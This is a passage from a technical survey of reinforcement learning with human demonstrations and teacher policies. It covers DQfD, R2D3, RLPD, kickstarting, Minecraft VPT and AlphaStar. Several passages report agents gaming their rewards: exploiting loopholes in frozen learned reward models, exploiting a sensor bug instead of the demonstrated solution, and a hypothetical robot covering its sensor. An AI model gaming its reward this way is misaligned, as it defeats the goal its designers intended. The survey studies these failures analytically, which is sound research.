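| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

The demonstrations helped most where rewards are sparse. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb, jump and fetch keys through long stretches without points, and the baseline scored almost nothing. A few minutes of human play gave DQfD a large head start in almost every game, but the lead didn't always last. In the full table, the baseline's best window scored higher than DQfD's in 22 of the 42 games, though often by little.

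On Pitfall, Hester and colleagues report 394.0 as DQfD's best score over a 3-million-step window, but their table of record scores gives 50.8 and their full results give 57.3. According to their survey of earlier work, any of these would be the first positive score by a learning agent on the game. All three are far below the human's worst episode, which scored 3,662.

Hester and colleagues also tested DQfD with parts removed in two games where it had done especially well, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started much lower and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt early performance nearly as much. They then compared DQfD with three earlier ways of using the same demonstrations. One only filled the replay memory with demonstrations at the start, and another mixed them into every batch. Neither had an imitation loss, and both did much worse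 than DQfD and the third method, which had a different form of imitation loss. This is good evidence that the imitation loss mattered in this setup, but it comes from only two games, and later work weakened the conclusion.

### When the demonstrator's action is second best

Since the margin loss stays on for demonstrations throughout training, it can make an agent keep a human habit that the reward doesn't support. Suppose that in some state the demonstrator's action is worth 5.0 and another action is worth 5.5. Suppose also that training samples the demonstration and one of the agent's own records of the better action equally often, with one squared Q-learning loss on each. Writing Q_E for the estimate of the demonstrator's action and Q_B for the better one, training minimises

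(Q_E − 5.0)² + (Q_B − 5.5)² + (Q_B + 0.8 − Q_E)

as long as the last term is positive. The minimum is at Q_E = 5.5 and Q_B = 5.0. The two values have swapped, so the agent chooses the worse action and believes it is worth 5.5.

The pull of the margin loss doesn't grow with the size of the disagreement. In this example it moves each estimate by half a point, so it reverses the order only if the better action leads by less than 1. If the better action were worth 8, the estimates would be 5.5 for the demonstrator's action and 7.5 for the better one, and the agent would choose the better one.

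More experience also weakens the effect. When the agent has nine of its own records of each action for every demonstration, the estimates are 5.05 and 5.44, and it chooses correctly. But an agent that already prefers the demonstrator's action rarely collects the records that would correct that preference. DQfD acts at random 1 per cent of the time, so it would try one particular alternative out of 18 about once in 1,800 visits. Brys and colleagues turned demonstrations into potentials, which can't change the optimal policy in this way.

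Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gradually phased out the margin loss during training to test its effect. Scores rose in the driving game Enduro, where their demonstrator was poor, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The loss is therefore better phased out in games the human plays badly and kept in games where the agent can't find the reward alone.

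An agent can still move far from its demonstrations, as DQfD appears to have done in Road Runner. Hester and colleagues note that agents typically learn to beat humans at this game with a score exploit that looks very different from human play. DQfD had only 5,574 human transitions to learn from, and the best demonstration scored 20,200. The demonstrations put it ahead of the baseline for the first 36 million steps, after which both scored about 50,000, two and a half times the best human score. A score that high strongly suggests that DQfD found the exploit too.

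### Clipped and logarithmic rewards

DQfD also changed the reward. The original DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 for stable training, so in Private Eye it had no reason to prefer an event worth 25,000 points to one worth 10. Hester and colleagues concluded that many of the games where their human beat DQN came down to this clipping. They replaced it with

r_agent = sign(r) × log(1 + |r|)

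With natural logarithms, a reward of 10 becomes 2.4 and a reward of 25,000 becomes 10.1. The agent can now tell them apart, but it still isn't maximising the score. Ignoring discounting, five rewards of 10 become 12.0 in total, so the agent prefers them to a single reward of 25,000. With clipping, it would prefer even two rewards of 10 to the larger reward.

The comparison between DQfD and the baseline is fair because both used the same logarithmic rewards. Comparisons with earlier published results isolate the effect of demonstrations less clearly. DQfD set records in 11 games, but in four of them (Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone and Gravitar) the baseline without demonstrations scored even higher, so the demonstrations can't be the reason for those four records.

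*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) keeps the original goal by compressing the whole action value instead of each reward. The paper proves that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the environment is deterministic. The guarantee fails if outcomes are random. The compression maps 100 points to 10.05 and 250 points to 17.34, so the agent prefers a certain 100 to an even chance of 250 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 125 on average.

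They tested the method on the same 42 games, with a discount rate of 0.999 instead of 0.99 and 128 copies of the agent gathering experience. Demonstrations made up a quarter of every batch, and they did no pretraining. The larger of their two networks beat an average human in 40 games and the best demonstration in 34. It scored 27,926 on Montezuma's Revenge and 3,997 on Pitfall.

The margin loss applied only to the single best human episode, and dropping it made no significant difference in tests on six games. But removing the demonstrations badly hurt performance in games with sparse rewards.

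### Demonstrations with a learned reward

Ibarz and colleagues trained DQfD on a learned reward instead of the game score. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a neural network learned a reward that explained the choices. Most of the experiments used a simulated annotator that judged by the true score, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the real one. The agent first imitated the demonstrations, then trained on the learned reward for 50 million steps while the annotator made up to 6,800 comparisons.

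Across nine games, the combination beat pure imitation in all but Private Eye. Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q-Bert, made little difference in most of the other games, and hurt performance in Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

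Human annotators did worse than the simulated annotator in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because they tried to shape the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. When annotators favoured clips that seemed to explore in a promising direction, the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour. Demonstrations guided exploration more consistently. The same research group tested both approaches in the same games, and demonstrations caused fewer problems than attempts at reward shaping, except where the human played poorly.

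Demonstrations did not make the learned reward safe to maximise, however. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the model. The new agents presumably still trained with DQfD, in which case neither the stored demonstrations nor the margin loss prevented the exploit. Collecting comparisons throughout training did work, since an annotator could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared, and exploitation persisted only with frozen models.

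DQfD was also sensitive to small differences between the demonstrations and the agent's own images. When the researchers blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the two, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### Keeping the data and dropping the imitation loss

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), a robotics paper, explains that adding a cloning loss alone to reinforcement learning keeps the policy from improving much beyond the demonstrator, because the loss always pulls the policy back. When this happens, one option is to leave out the imitation loss and treat demonstrations purely as experience.

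Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, trained an agent called R2D3 with a Q-learning loss and no imitation term. Each training batch mixed in demonstrations at a fixed rate. They built eight tasks in a 3D world whose layout changed every episode, so the agent couldn't succeed by replaying recorded actions. In one task, it had to find a bat, knock a ball off a plinth, carry the ball to a sensor and walk through the door that opened. With 100 demonstrations per task, R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the human average in four. Neither behavioral cloning nor the same agent without demonstrations learned any of them.

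R2D3 worked best when a very small but nonzero share of each batch came from demonstrations. The demonstrations changed where the agent explored even before it earned any reward. In a task that required pushing a block onto a sensor, an agent trained without demonstrations was still wandering at random after 5 billion steps. R2D3 was moving the blocks much more often by then, although it began to learn from reward only after about 20 billion steps.

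R2D3 also found an exploit its demonstrators hadn't used. In one task, the player had to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a wall sensor and held a door open. All hundred demonstrations showed this solution, but the agent instead exploited a bug in the environment, where pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way kept the sensor active after the block was gone. The reward didn't distinguish between the two solutions, and nothing else in the training objective favoured the demonstrated one.

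*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) simplified the approach further. Its method, RLPD, uses no pretraining or imitation loss. Half of each batch comes from earlier data, which may be expert demonstrations or mediocre play, and the other half comes from the agent's own experience.

This brings back the problem that DQfD's margin loss solved, in which the network may give untried actions far too high a value. RLPD limits the damage with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that the size of an action value can't exceed that of the last layer's weights. An untried action can still be overvalued, but the agent can try it and learn how good it is. DQfD couldn't do this during pretraining because it wasn't yet playing.

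RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods on 21 simulated control tasks, and on one, opening a door with a robot hand, it scored 2.5 times the previous best. In a harder test with the hand, Ball and colleagues kept only the 22 human demonstrations out of 500 recorded attempts. RLPD still did better than earlier work, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any task. Unlike R2D3, it wasn't very sensitive to the share of earlier data, and an even split of earlier and new data was the best compromise. Filling the memory with earlier data at the start and then adding new experience gave worse or less stable results.

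RLPD has become a standard component in robot learning. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots by reinforcement learning, uses it as its core algorithm. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restores pretraining. It runs a million updates on the earlier data, a special training phase over 25,000 steps of live interaction, and then 275,000 more steps with RLPD's half-and-half batches. *USER* (2026), a system for training robots in the real world, includes RLPD with demonstrations as half of each batch. It also includes HG-DAgger, an imitation method in which a human takes over when the robot goes wrong and the policy learns to copy the corrections.

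## DeepMind Lab, Minecraft and a teacher penalty that fades out

When Ibarz and colleagues phased out DQfD's imitation loss, Atari scores rose in a game the human played badly and fell in games where the agent couldn't find the reward alone. In the same year, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues at DeepMind made the phasing-out part of their method. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they trained a student agent with help from a teacher agent they had already trained. The teacher's influence shrank until the student was learning from reward alone.

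### How kickstarting works

The student does all the playing. In each state it reaches, the teacher network receives the same input and outputs a probability for every action, but those actions are never carried out. At update k the student minimises

loss = reinforcement learning loss − beta_k × sum over actions a of pi0(a|s) × ln pi(a|s)

where pi0 is the teacher, pi is the student and beta_k is the penalty weight at that update. The sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy between teacher and student. As with a cloning loss, lowering it amounts to lowering KL(pi0 || pi). Kickstarting is therefore a loss-term penalty with the reference policy first.

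A recording contains only the action the demonstrator took in each state they visited, whereas a teacher network gives its full set of action probabilities in any state, including states the student reaches only by making mistakes. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared students that learned from the teacher's probabilities along their own paths with students that learned along the teacher's paths. In 1,000 random grid worlds, the students that learned along their own paths ended up closer to the teacher in the states they visited.

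Schmitt and colleagues relate their penalty to the entropy bonus, which many reinforcement learning algorithms add to keep the policy exploring. The bonus amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniformly random policy. Kickstarting replaces the random policy with a trained teacher and reverses the order of the divergence. The penalty isn't meant to turn the student into a copy of the teacher, just as the entropy bonus isn't meant to make the agent end up acting at random. Schmitt and colleagues also kept the ordinary entropy bonus so that the student would explore beyond what the teacher does.

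Population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, set the penalty weight beta_k. From time to time, each agent compares its score with that of another agent chosen at random. If the other agent is clearly better, the first copies its network weights and settings, then makes small random changes to the settings to continue the search. These settings included beta_k, the learning rate and the entropy bonus, so beta_k stayed high only as long as agents with a high beta_k scored better.

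Czarnecki and colleagues proved that kickstarting's penalty update isn't the gradient of any function, and that combining it with rewards can make training cycle forever. In their example, the teacher can distinguish two states that look the same to the student. An extra reward term that penalizes the learner for diverging from the teacher at the next step restores convergence, and makes the method close to a reward-term penalty. The usual entropy bonus has the same flaw, yet researchers use it widely without trouble, perhaps because they lower the learning rate or stop training before any cycling appears. If the penalty weight beta_k falls to zero, the penalty can't cause cycling after that point.

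### Results on DeepMind Lab

DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds, including mazes, foraging and visual search. A score of 100 on a task means human performance. The overall score is the average over the tasks, with each task capped at 100. Schmitt and colleagues used a small network with 2 convolutional layers as the teacher and a large one with 15 as the student.

After 10 billion frames of play, the small teacher scored 39.7, a large network without a teacher scored 51.9, and the kickstarted student scored 56.9. The student matched the teacher's final score after about 1 billion frames. It reached a score of 30 about seven times faster than the large network without a teacher, but a score of 50 only about one and a half times faster. These counts exclude the frames used to train the teacher.

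Population-based training had cut the penalty weight to nearly zero by 2 billion frames. To find out how much this mattered, Schmitt and colleagues also trained students with schedules fixed in advance.

| Penalty weight | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 by 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
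| From 1 to 0 by 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 by 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 by 1 billion frames | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 by 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 by 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Set by population-based training | 39.4 | 56.9 |

This is direct evidence of distortion by a KL penalty. The constant and fading runs use the same teacher, student network, reward and frame count, and differ only in how the penalty weight changes. After 1 billion frames, all the kickstarted students scored about 40, roughly the teacher's final score. Over the next 9 billion frames, the student with a constant weight of 1 stayed near that level, gaining 1.2 points, and finished more than 10 points below a network that never had a teacher. The student whose penalty weight fell to zero by 2 billion frames gained more than 20 points.

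The ceiling follows from the formula for a reference-first penalty. Suppose the teacher picks the better of two actions only 10 per cent of the time, and the better action earns 1 more in reward. With a penalty weight (beta) of 1, the optimal student picks it 32 per cent of the time. With beta at 0.1 the figure is 91 per cent, and with no penalty the student always picks it. If the weight is fixed, more training doesn't remove the ceiling, because the optimum itself lies between the teacher and the best policy.

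Schmitt and colleagues tried only two constant weights with the single teacher, and a much smaller constant might have left the student room to improve. A temporary penalty could also do harm, since two of the slower schedules finished slightly below the network trained without a teacher. Starting the weight at 2 instead of 1, with the same end point of 2 billion frames, lowered the score by 9 points. Each score averages the best three agents in a population, so some of that gap may be chance, but the best schedule was not obvious in advance. Researchers who train language models to imitate a teacher have since described the teacher limiting the student in the same way. *SMOPD* (2026) adds a reward term to get past this limit, and *SG-OPD* (2026) fades out its teacher's examples after the early stage of training.

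### A separate teacher for each task

Schmitt and colleagues then gave the student a separate expert teacher for each task, and the score rose to 73.8. The student reached a score of 50 after 0.85 billion frames, compared with 8.14 billion for the network without teachers. A student of the same design trained only to match the experts, without any reward, did clearly worse and fell further behind as training went on.

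Two of the tasks were versions of laser tag in a maze, and one of them had a bad teacher. With three opponents, encounters are frequent and the expert learned to play well. With only one opponent, rewards are so rare that neither the expert for that version nor the multi-task agent trained from scratch learned to play it. The kickstarted student learned both versions, and what it had learned from the three-opponent expert carried over to the harder game. Its penalty weight for the failed expert quickly fell to zero, because agents with less weight on that expert scored better and the others copied their settings. Across the whole suite, though, separate weights for each teacher were hardly better than one shared weight.

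In another task the agent must find a goal in a maze several times from different starting points, so it helps to remember the layout. The multi-task agent trained from scratch never learned to remember it. The student did, even though the penalty applies only to its choice of actions. To predict the expert's moves after a restart, the student had to use information from before the restart, so learning to predict them also taught it to remember.

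### Cloning Minecraft players from internet video

A kickstarted student needs a competent teacher, and for many tasks no such agent exists. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained one for Minecraft from videos of people playing. The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, at 20 actions per second. Collecting one log from a tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so a policy that attacks with probability one half at each step would succeed about once in a billion billion tries.

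Videos show what happened on screen but not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model that infers actions from video. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the model sees the frames after an action as well as those before it. The model identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy. The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of internet video and trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

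The cloned policy, which Baker and colleagues call the foundation model, chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and sometimes made a crafting table, the workbench that unlocks most tools. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44. Baker and colleagues then trained it further by cloning about 3,000 hours of video in which players were starting a new game. This early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new skills.

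### Fine-tuning on rewards for each item

The reinforcement learning task was to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes of starting in a new world. This usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. The player has to make a series of tools, each needed to collect the material for the next. OpenAI, which did the work, rewarded each item in the sequence to make the task tractable.

| Stage | Items and quantities rewarded | Reward for the full quantity of each item |
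|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestones, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 1 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Diamond | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes, without limit | 8 for every three diamonds, 8 for each pickaxe |

An agent can earn 24 points from this list without collecting a diamond. It keeps them whether or not it makes the diamond pickaxe, so the rewards aren't potential-based and can change the optimal policy. Baker and colleagues set the quantities by estimating what a human player would gather. They divided each item's reward by its quantity so that the agent wouldn't concentrate on planks and neglect the crafting table. They acknowledge that the rewards could still mislead the agent. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the cobblestone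 reward is to dig straight down, leaving behind the crafting table it needs to make the stone pickaxe.

During this training, Baker and colleagues replaced the usual entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the cloned policy. When an agent doesn't know which action is best, an entropy bonus favours random actions, which achieve almost nothing in Minecraft. The KL penalty instead favours what a human player would probably do. The penalty is KL(pi0 || pi), with the arguments in the same order as in kickstarting, and its weight starts at 0.2 and is multiplied by 0.9995 after each iteration. They found that a high weight kept the agent from optimising the reward and a low one failed to protect the cloned skills, so they started with a fairly high weight and let it decay.

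They ran about 4,000 iterations, some 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, and compared four agents.

| Starting policy | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Entropy bonus only | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Foundation model | Decaying KL penalty | Reward near 13; reached iron ore and furnaces but never smelted iron |
| Early-game model | Decaying KL penalty | Reward near 25; made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes |
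| Early-game model | None | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables; stalled after about 100,000 episodes |

The third agent found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Paid players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in 15 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent. The agent did better than the players up to finding diamonds, but much worse at making the diamond pickaxe.

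The agent trained without a penalty ended up making only the four items its starting policy could already make. Baker and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The cloned policy had been trained on examples of players making wooden pickaxes and smelting iron, so it probably had some latent ability to do both. But while the agent was learning to chop wood, it got no reward for those later skills, and the updates overwrote them before they could earn any.

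At the normal learning rate, the agent without a penalty didn't even learn to collect logs, so Baker and colleagues tried five rates and reported the best, about a seventh of the normal one. They suspect that the penalty also prevents very large updates early in training, when the agent's value estimates are still untrained. If so, part of the gap comes from the penalty limiting the size of each update, apart from the information it carries about how to play. Each result comes from a single training run because of the cost.

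This experiment combined a reference policy with reward shaping, so it doesn't show whether a reference policy could replace shaping. The run from random initialization shows that the item rewards weren't enough on their own. Baker and colleagues report no run that rewarded only the pickaxe, and such a run would very probably have failed, since the foundation model never smelted iron on its own. The reference policy made the first rewards reachable, and the item rewards guided the agent past the point the cloned policy had reached.

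In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a later agent called Dreamer learned to collect diamonds from scratch, without human examples, and every copy trained succeeded within 100 million steps. But its developers had made blocks easier to break, so the agent didn't have to hold a key down for long. Holding the key down was the step where random exploration failed in Baker and colleagues' setting.

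### What a faded penalty leaves behind

Once the weight reaches zero, the learner optimises only the reward, so the optimal policy is the same as if there had never been a reference. Potential-based shaping gives the same guarantee. Baker and colleagues justify letting their penalty decay on the grounds that the optimal policy is eventually unaffected, but in their run the weight had only fallen to about 0.027 by the end, some 13 per cent of its starting value, so the guarantee did not apply.

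A reference penalty can affect the final result even after its weight reaches zero and it no longer changes the optimum. The two agents that started from different cloned policies had the same rewards and the same schedule, yet one ended near 13 and the other near 25. In DeepMind Lab, the best student trained for 8 billion frames after its penalty reached zero and still finished 9 points above the network without a teacher. In both cases, the reference determined which behaviours the learner tried first, and so which rewards it found.

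The teacher's effect can also be temporary. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) tested a teacher loss that shrank by 25 per cent at each training interval and one that was removed after three intervals. With either, the agent matched the teacher after about 20 episodes, while an unaided agent took five times as long. By about episode 180, the unaided agent had caught up. A fading teacher mostly saves time when the agent could learn the task from the reward alone in reasonable time. It changes the outcome when exploration from scratch would fail or settle on a worse policy.

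A reference can also keep a learner away from a better strategy. Suppose at the start of a task the reference goes left 99 per cent of the time, for a reward of 1. A reward of 3 lies to the right, behind five more choices between two options, and the reference makes each of them correctly only 10 per cent of the time. A learner that acts like the reference finds the larger reward once in ten million episodes. In 1.4 million episodes it has about one chance in eight of finding it at all, while a learner that chose at random would find it about once in 64 episodes. Fading the penalty doesn't help, because although the objective then favours going right, the learner has no experience of the reward there, and training has meanwhile made it even more likely to go left.

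How much skill survives also depends on which states the penalty covers. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, tested this on the dungeon game NetHack, with a policy cloned from a rule-based bot. The clone scored about 5,000 points. Plain fine-tuning made it worse, and fine-tuning with a fading kickstarting penalty took it past 10,000. But the agent still lost much of its skill at a block-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon. Kickstarting compares the student with the teacher only in states the student visits, and it didn't reach the puzzle early in training. A cloning loss on the bot's recorded games preserved the skill because it kept training the agent on the puzzle throughout.

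Kickstarting failed completely in Wołczyk and colleagues' version of Montezuma's Revenge, where the starting policy had trained only on the rooms from the seventh onwards and then had to play the whole game. In the first rooms, the penalty pulled the student towards the outputs of a network that had never trained on those rooms. A cloning loss worked because it applied only to states from the later rooms, where the policy was competent. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that when the starting policy is poor, methods that preserve it also stop it from improving. Tao, Genc and colleagues (2021) had already noted in *REPAINT* that kickstarting usually gains little when the new task is very different from the teacher's. Their method adds training on the teacher's own play, but keeps only the actions that were better than expected under the new task's reward.

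All of these schemes rely on the reward alone once the teacher penalty has faded out. That is reasonable in DeepMind Lab, where the score is the objective, but it is a mistake when the reward is a faulty proxy. In the cleaning robot's case, the robot ends up covering its sensor every time if the penalty fades to zero. Population-based training wouldn't detect the problem either, because it selects agents by the same score and would favour those that dropped the penalty early.

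Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, had more reason to distrust their reward. Their agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded data. It practises inside a learned simulation and receives rewards from a learned model, and both are likely to be least accurate in situations the recordings don't cover. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 keeps the agent close to a frozen copy of its cloned policy. Unlike Baker and colleagues, they put the learner first in the divergence, which most heavily penalises the learner for taking actions the reference rarely takes.

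## StarCraft II and AlphaStar's use of human games

Unlike in Dreamer 4's learned simulation, the reward in Go and StarCraft II is the true objective, winning, so a reference policy isn't needed to guard against a faulty reward. It can still make the first wins reachable and keep a learner from forgetting strategies it will need later.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

To build AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a DeepMind team led by David Silver first trained a neural network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from strong human players' games. They then trained a copy further by reinforcement learning against earlier versions of itself. This copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original network.

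AlphaGo chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and its network's probabilities determine which moves the search examines first. The imitative network worked better in that role than the reinforced one. Silver's team suggested that this was because a search needs a range of candidates, and human players spread their choices over several promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Korbak and colleagues call this loss of variety distribution collapse. The reinforced network was still useful, because its games gave AlphaGo a better estimate of which side was winning.

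AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started from random play and trained its network to predict the moves that its own search chose, so the training targets improved as the network did. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver's team also trained a network of the same design on human games, which predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

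Human games sped up AlphaGo's early training and turned out to be unnecessary for Go. But unlike StarCraft II, Go has at most 361 moves per turn, lets both players see the whole board, and allows a program to simulate the consequences of a move exactly.

### The exploration problem in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies in real time, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings, and sees enemy units only when their own units are near enough. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent that plays the full game. At each step it chooses among roughly 10^26 possible actions, and a game takes thousands of steps. The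 main reward comes only at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting.

Discovering a new strategy under this reward is very hard. A policy that has learned to build ground units and use them well will use flying units badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages it from trying them. Random exploration has almost no chance of producing the thousands of correct steps that would show how strong flying units can be. According to DeepMind's announcement of the result, *AlphaStar* (2019), an agent without prior knowledge would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies.

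### Supervised training, starting parameters and a lasting penalty

AlphaStar's prior knowledge came from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. Vinyals and colleagues trained one policy per race to predict the human's action at each step, then trained each policy further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This further training raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87 to 96 per cent in Protoss-versus-Protoss matches. The supervised stage was mainly meant to produce varied play. The resulting policies could build every unit in the game, and their play differed noticeably from one game to the next.

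Every agent then started reinforcement learning with the parameters of the supervised policy. Throughout training, Vinyals and colleagues also used that policy as a reference, adding a KL penalty to the loss for departing from its action probabilities. Kickstarting also adds its penalty to the loss, and DeepMind calls both methods forms of distillation, a term that usually implies that the reference comes first in the KL divergence. Unlike the kickstarting penalty, AlphaStar's never fades out.

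A constant penalty had kept Schmitt and colleagues' students near their teacher's level, but AlphaStar ended up far above its reference. The difference may come from the size of the penalty weight relative to the reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty weight beta is 0.01, the reference is the first argument of the KL divergence, and the reference is indifferent between two actions. If the better action raises the expected result of the game by 0.001, the optimal policy takes it 52 per cent of the time, and if it raises the expected result by 0.1, the optimal policy takes it 95 per cent of the time. Most single clicks in StarCraft barely affect who wins, so a small constant penalty keeps them close to human habit but lets decisions that matter move a long way from it.

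Training on human games also seems to have kept AlphaStar from exploiting its interface. The agent can select any set of units anywhere on the map, and it can target places outside its camera view more precisely than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues report that it doesn't appear to use these advantages, and they credit the human data. Their evidence is the opinion of Dario Wünsch, a professional player and co-author, who found the agent's control excellent but not superhuman. They didn't compare how agents trained with and without the penalty used the interface.

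### The strategy statistic z

The KL penalty applies to one action at a time, but a strategy takes shape over minutes. To convey whole strategies, Vinyals and colleagues summarised each human game in a statistic called z. It contains the build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, and cumulative statistics, which record the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game.

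AlphaStar's policy receives as input a statistic z, which summarizes the strategy a player used in a human game. During supervised training, the policy learned to predict the next actions of human players who followed a given z. The researchers set z to zero 10% of the time so that the network also learned to play without it. During reinforcement learning, the main agents often received a z drawn at random from human games, together with pseudo-rewards for following it.

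The pseudo-reward for the build order uses the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into another. Suppose the human built worker, worker, pylon, worker, gateway, and the agent built worker, pylon, worker, gateway, worker. The edit distance is 2, because removing the first worker from the human's list and adding one at the end gives the agent's list. A position-by-position comparison would count four errors, although the agent only delayed one worker. For the cumulative statistics, the pseudo-reward uses the Hamming distance, which counts the entries where two lists differ.

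Each type of pseudo-reward is active with probability 25 per cent. Otherwise it is zero, and the agent gets no direct reward for matching that part of z.

### Resetting the exploiters

An agent that trains only against itself can cycle through the same strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a league of 12 agents and periodically added frozen copies of them as opponents. Three were main agents, one per race, which trained against the whole league. Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

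The researchers also reset some agents to the supervised parameters, which had been learned from human games. Whenever a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or had reached a time limit, they froze a copy and reset the exploiter. League exploiters had a 25 per cent chance of a reset whenever a copy was frozen, and main agents were never reset.

Resetting an exploiter to the supervised policy returns it to the full range of human play, so it can develop a different attack instead of carrying its old specialism into the next attempt. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, deduced from the published figures that main exploiters trained for about 24 hours between resets and league exploiters for two days on average. They also noticed that the league exploiters kept getting stronger over the 44 days despite the resets, which implies that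 an agent could improve from the supervised policy to near the main agents' level between two resets.

### What each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human data contributed in a simplified setting, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, only main agents and 10 billion training steps. The agent played half its training games against its current self and half against its past versions, with more games against the ones it found hardest. The table gives Elo ratings, where a higher-rated player is expected to beat a lower-rated one and a bot that never acts is rated 0.

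| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Supervised training only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised parameters | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

The agent without human data finished below the game's "very easy" bot, which scored 418. Imitation alone comfortably beat the elite bot, which scored 603. Ten billion steps of reinforcement learning from that starting point added only 84 points, and including the KL penalty added another 380. Baker and colleagues saw something similar in Minecraft, where the agent without a penalty lost its latent skills before it could earn any reward from them.

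These gains depend on the order in which the changes were added. No agent had z without the penalty, so some of the 380 points might have been credited to z if it had been added first. The last step also combines two changes, giving the policy z and rewarding it for following z, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 140 points.

The test opponents were 40 agents from the early part of the full league and 17 agents that Vinyals and colleagues had trained to follow particular human strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. All of them had learned from human games, so the ratings favour agents that have seen human strategies. This bias can't explain a rating below the very easy bot, but it may inflate the gain from z.

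The ablation's ten billion steps were also few compared with training in the full league. Han and colleagues estimate that each main agent in the league contributed 86 frozen copies, one every 2 billion steps, which is about 17 times as much training. An agent without human data would presumably improve with that much training, though nothing in the ablation suggests it would come close.

### Ratings against human players

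AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, under limits on its speed and camera view that a professional player had approved. Battle.net rates players by MMR, a measure similar to Elo. Vinyals and colleagues tested the agents after supervised training, after 27 days of league training and after 44 days.

| Agent | Protoss | Terran | Zerg | Standing among ranked players |
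|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3,607 | 3,947 | 3,544 | Above 84 per cent |
| After 44 days in the league | 6,275 | 6,048 | 5,835 | Above 99.8 per cent |

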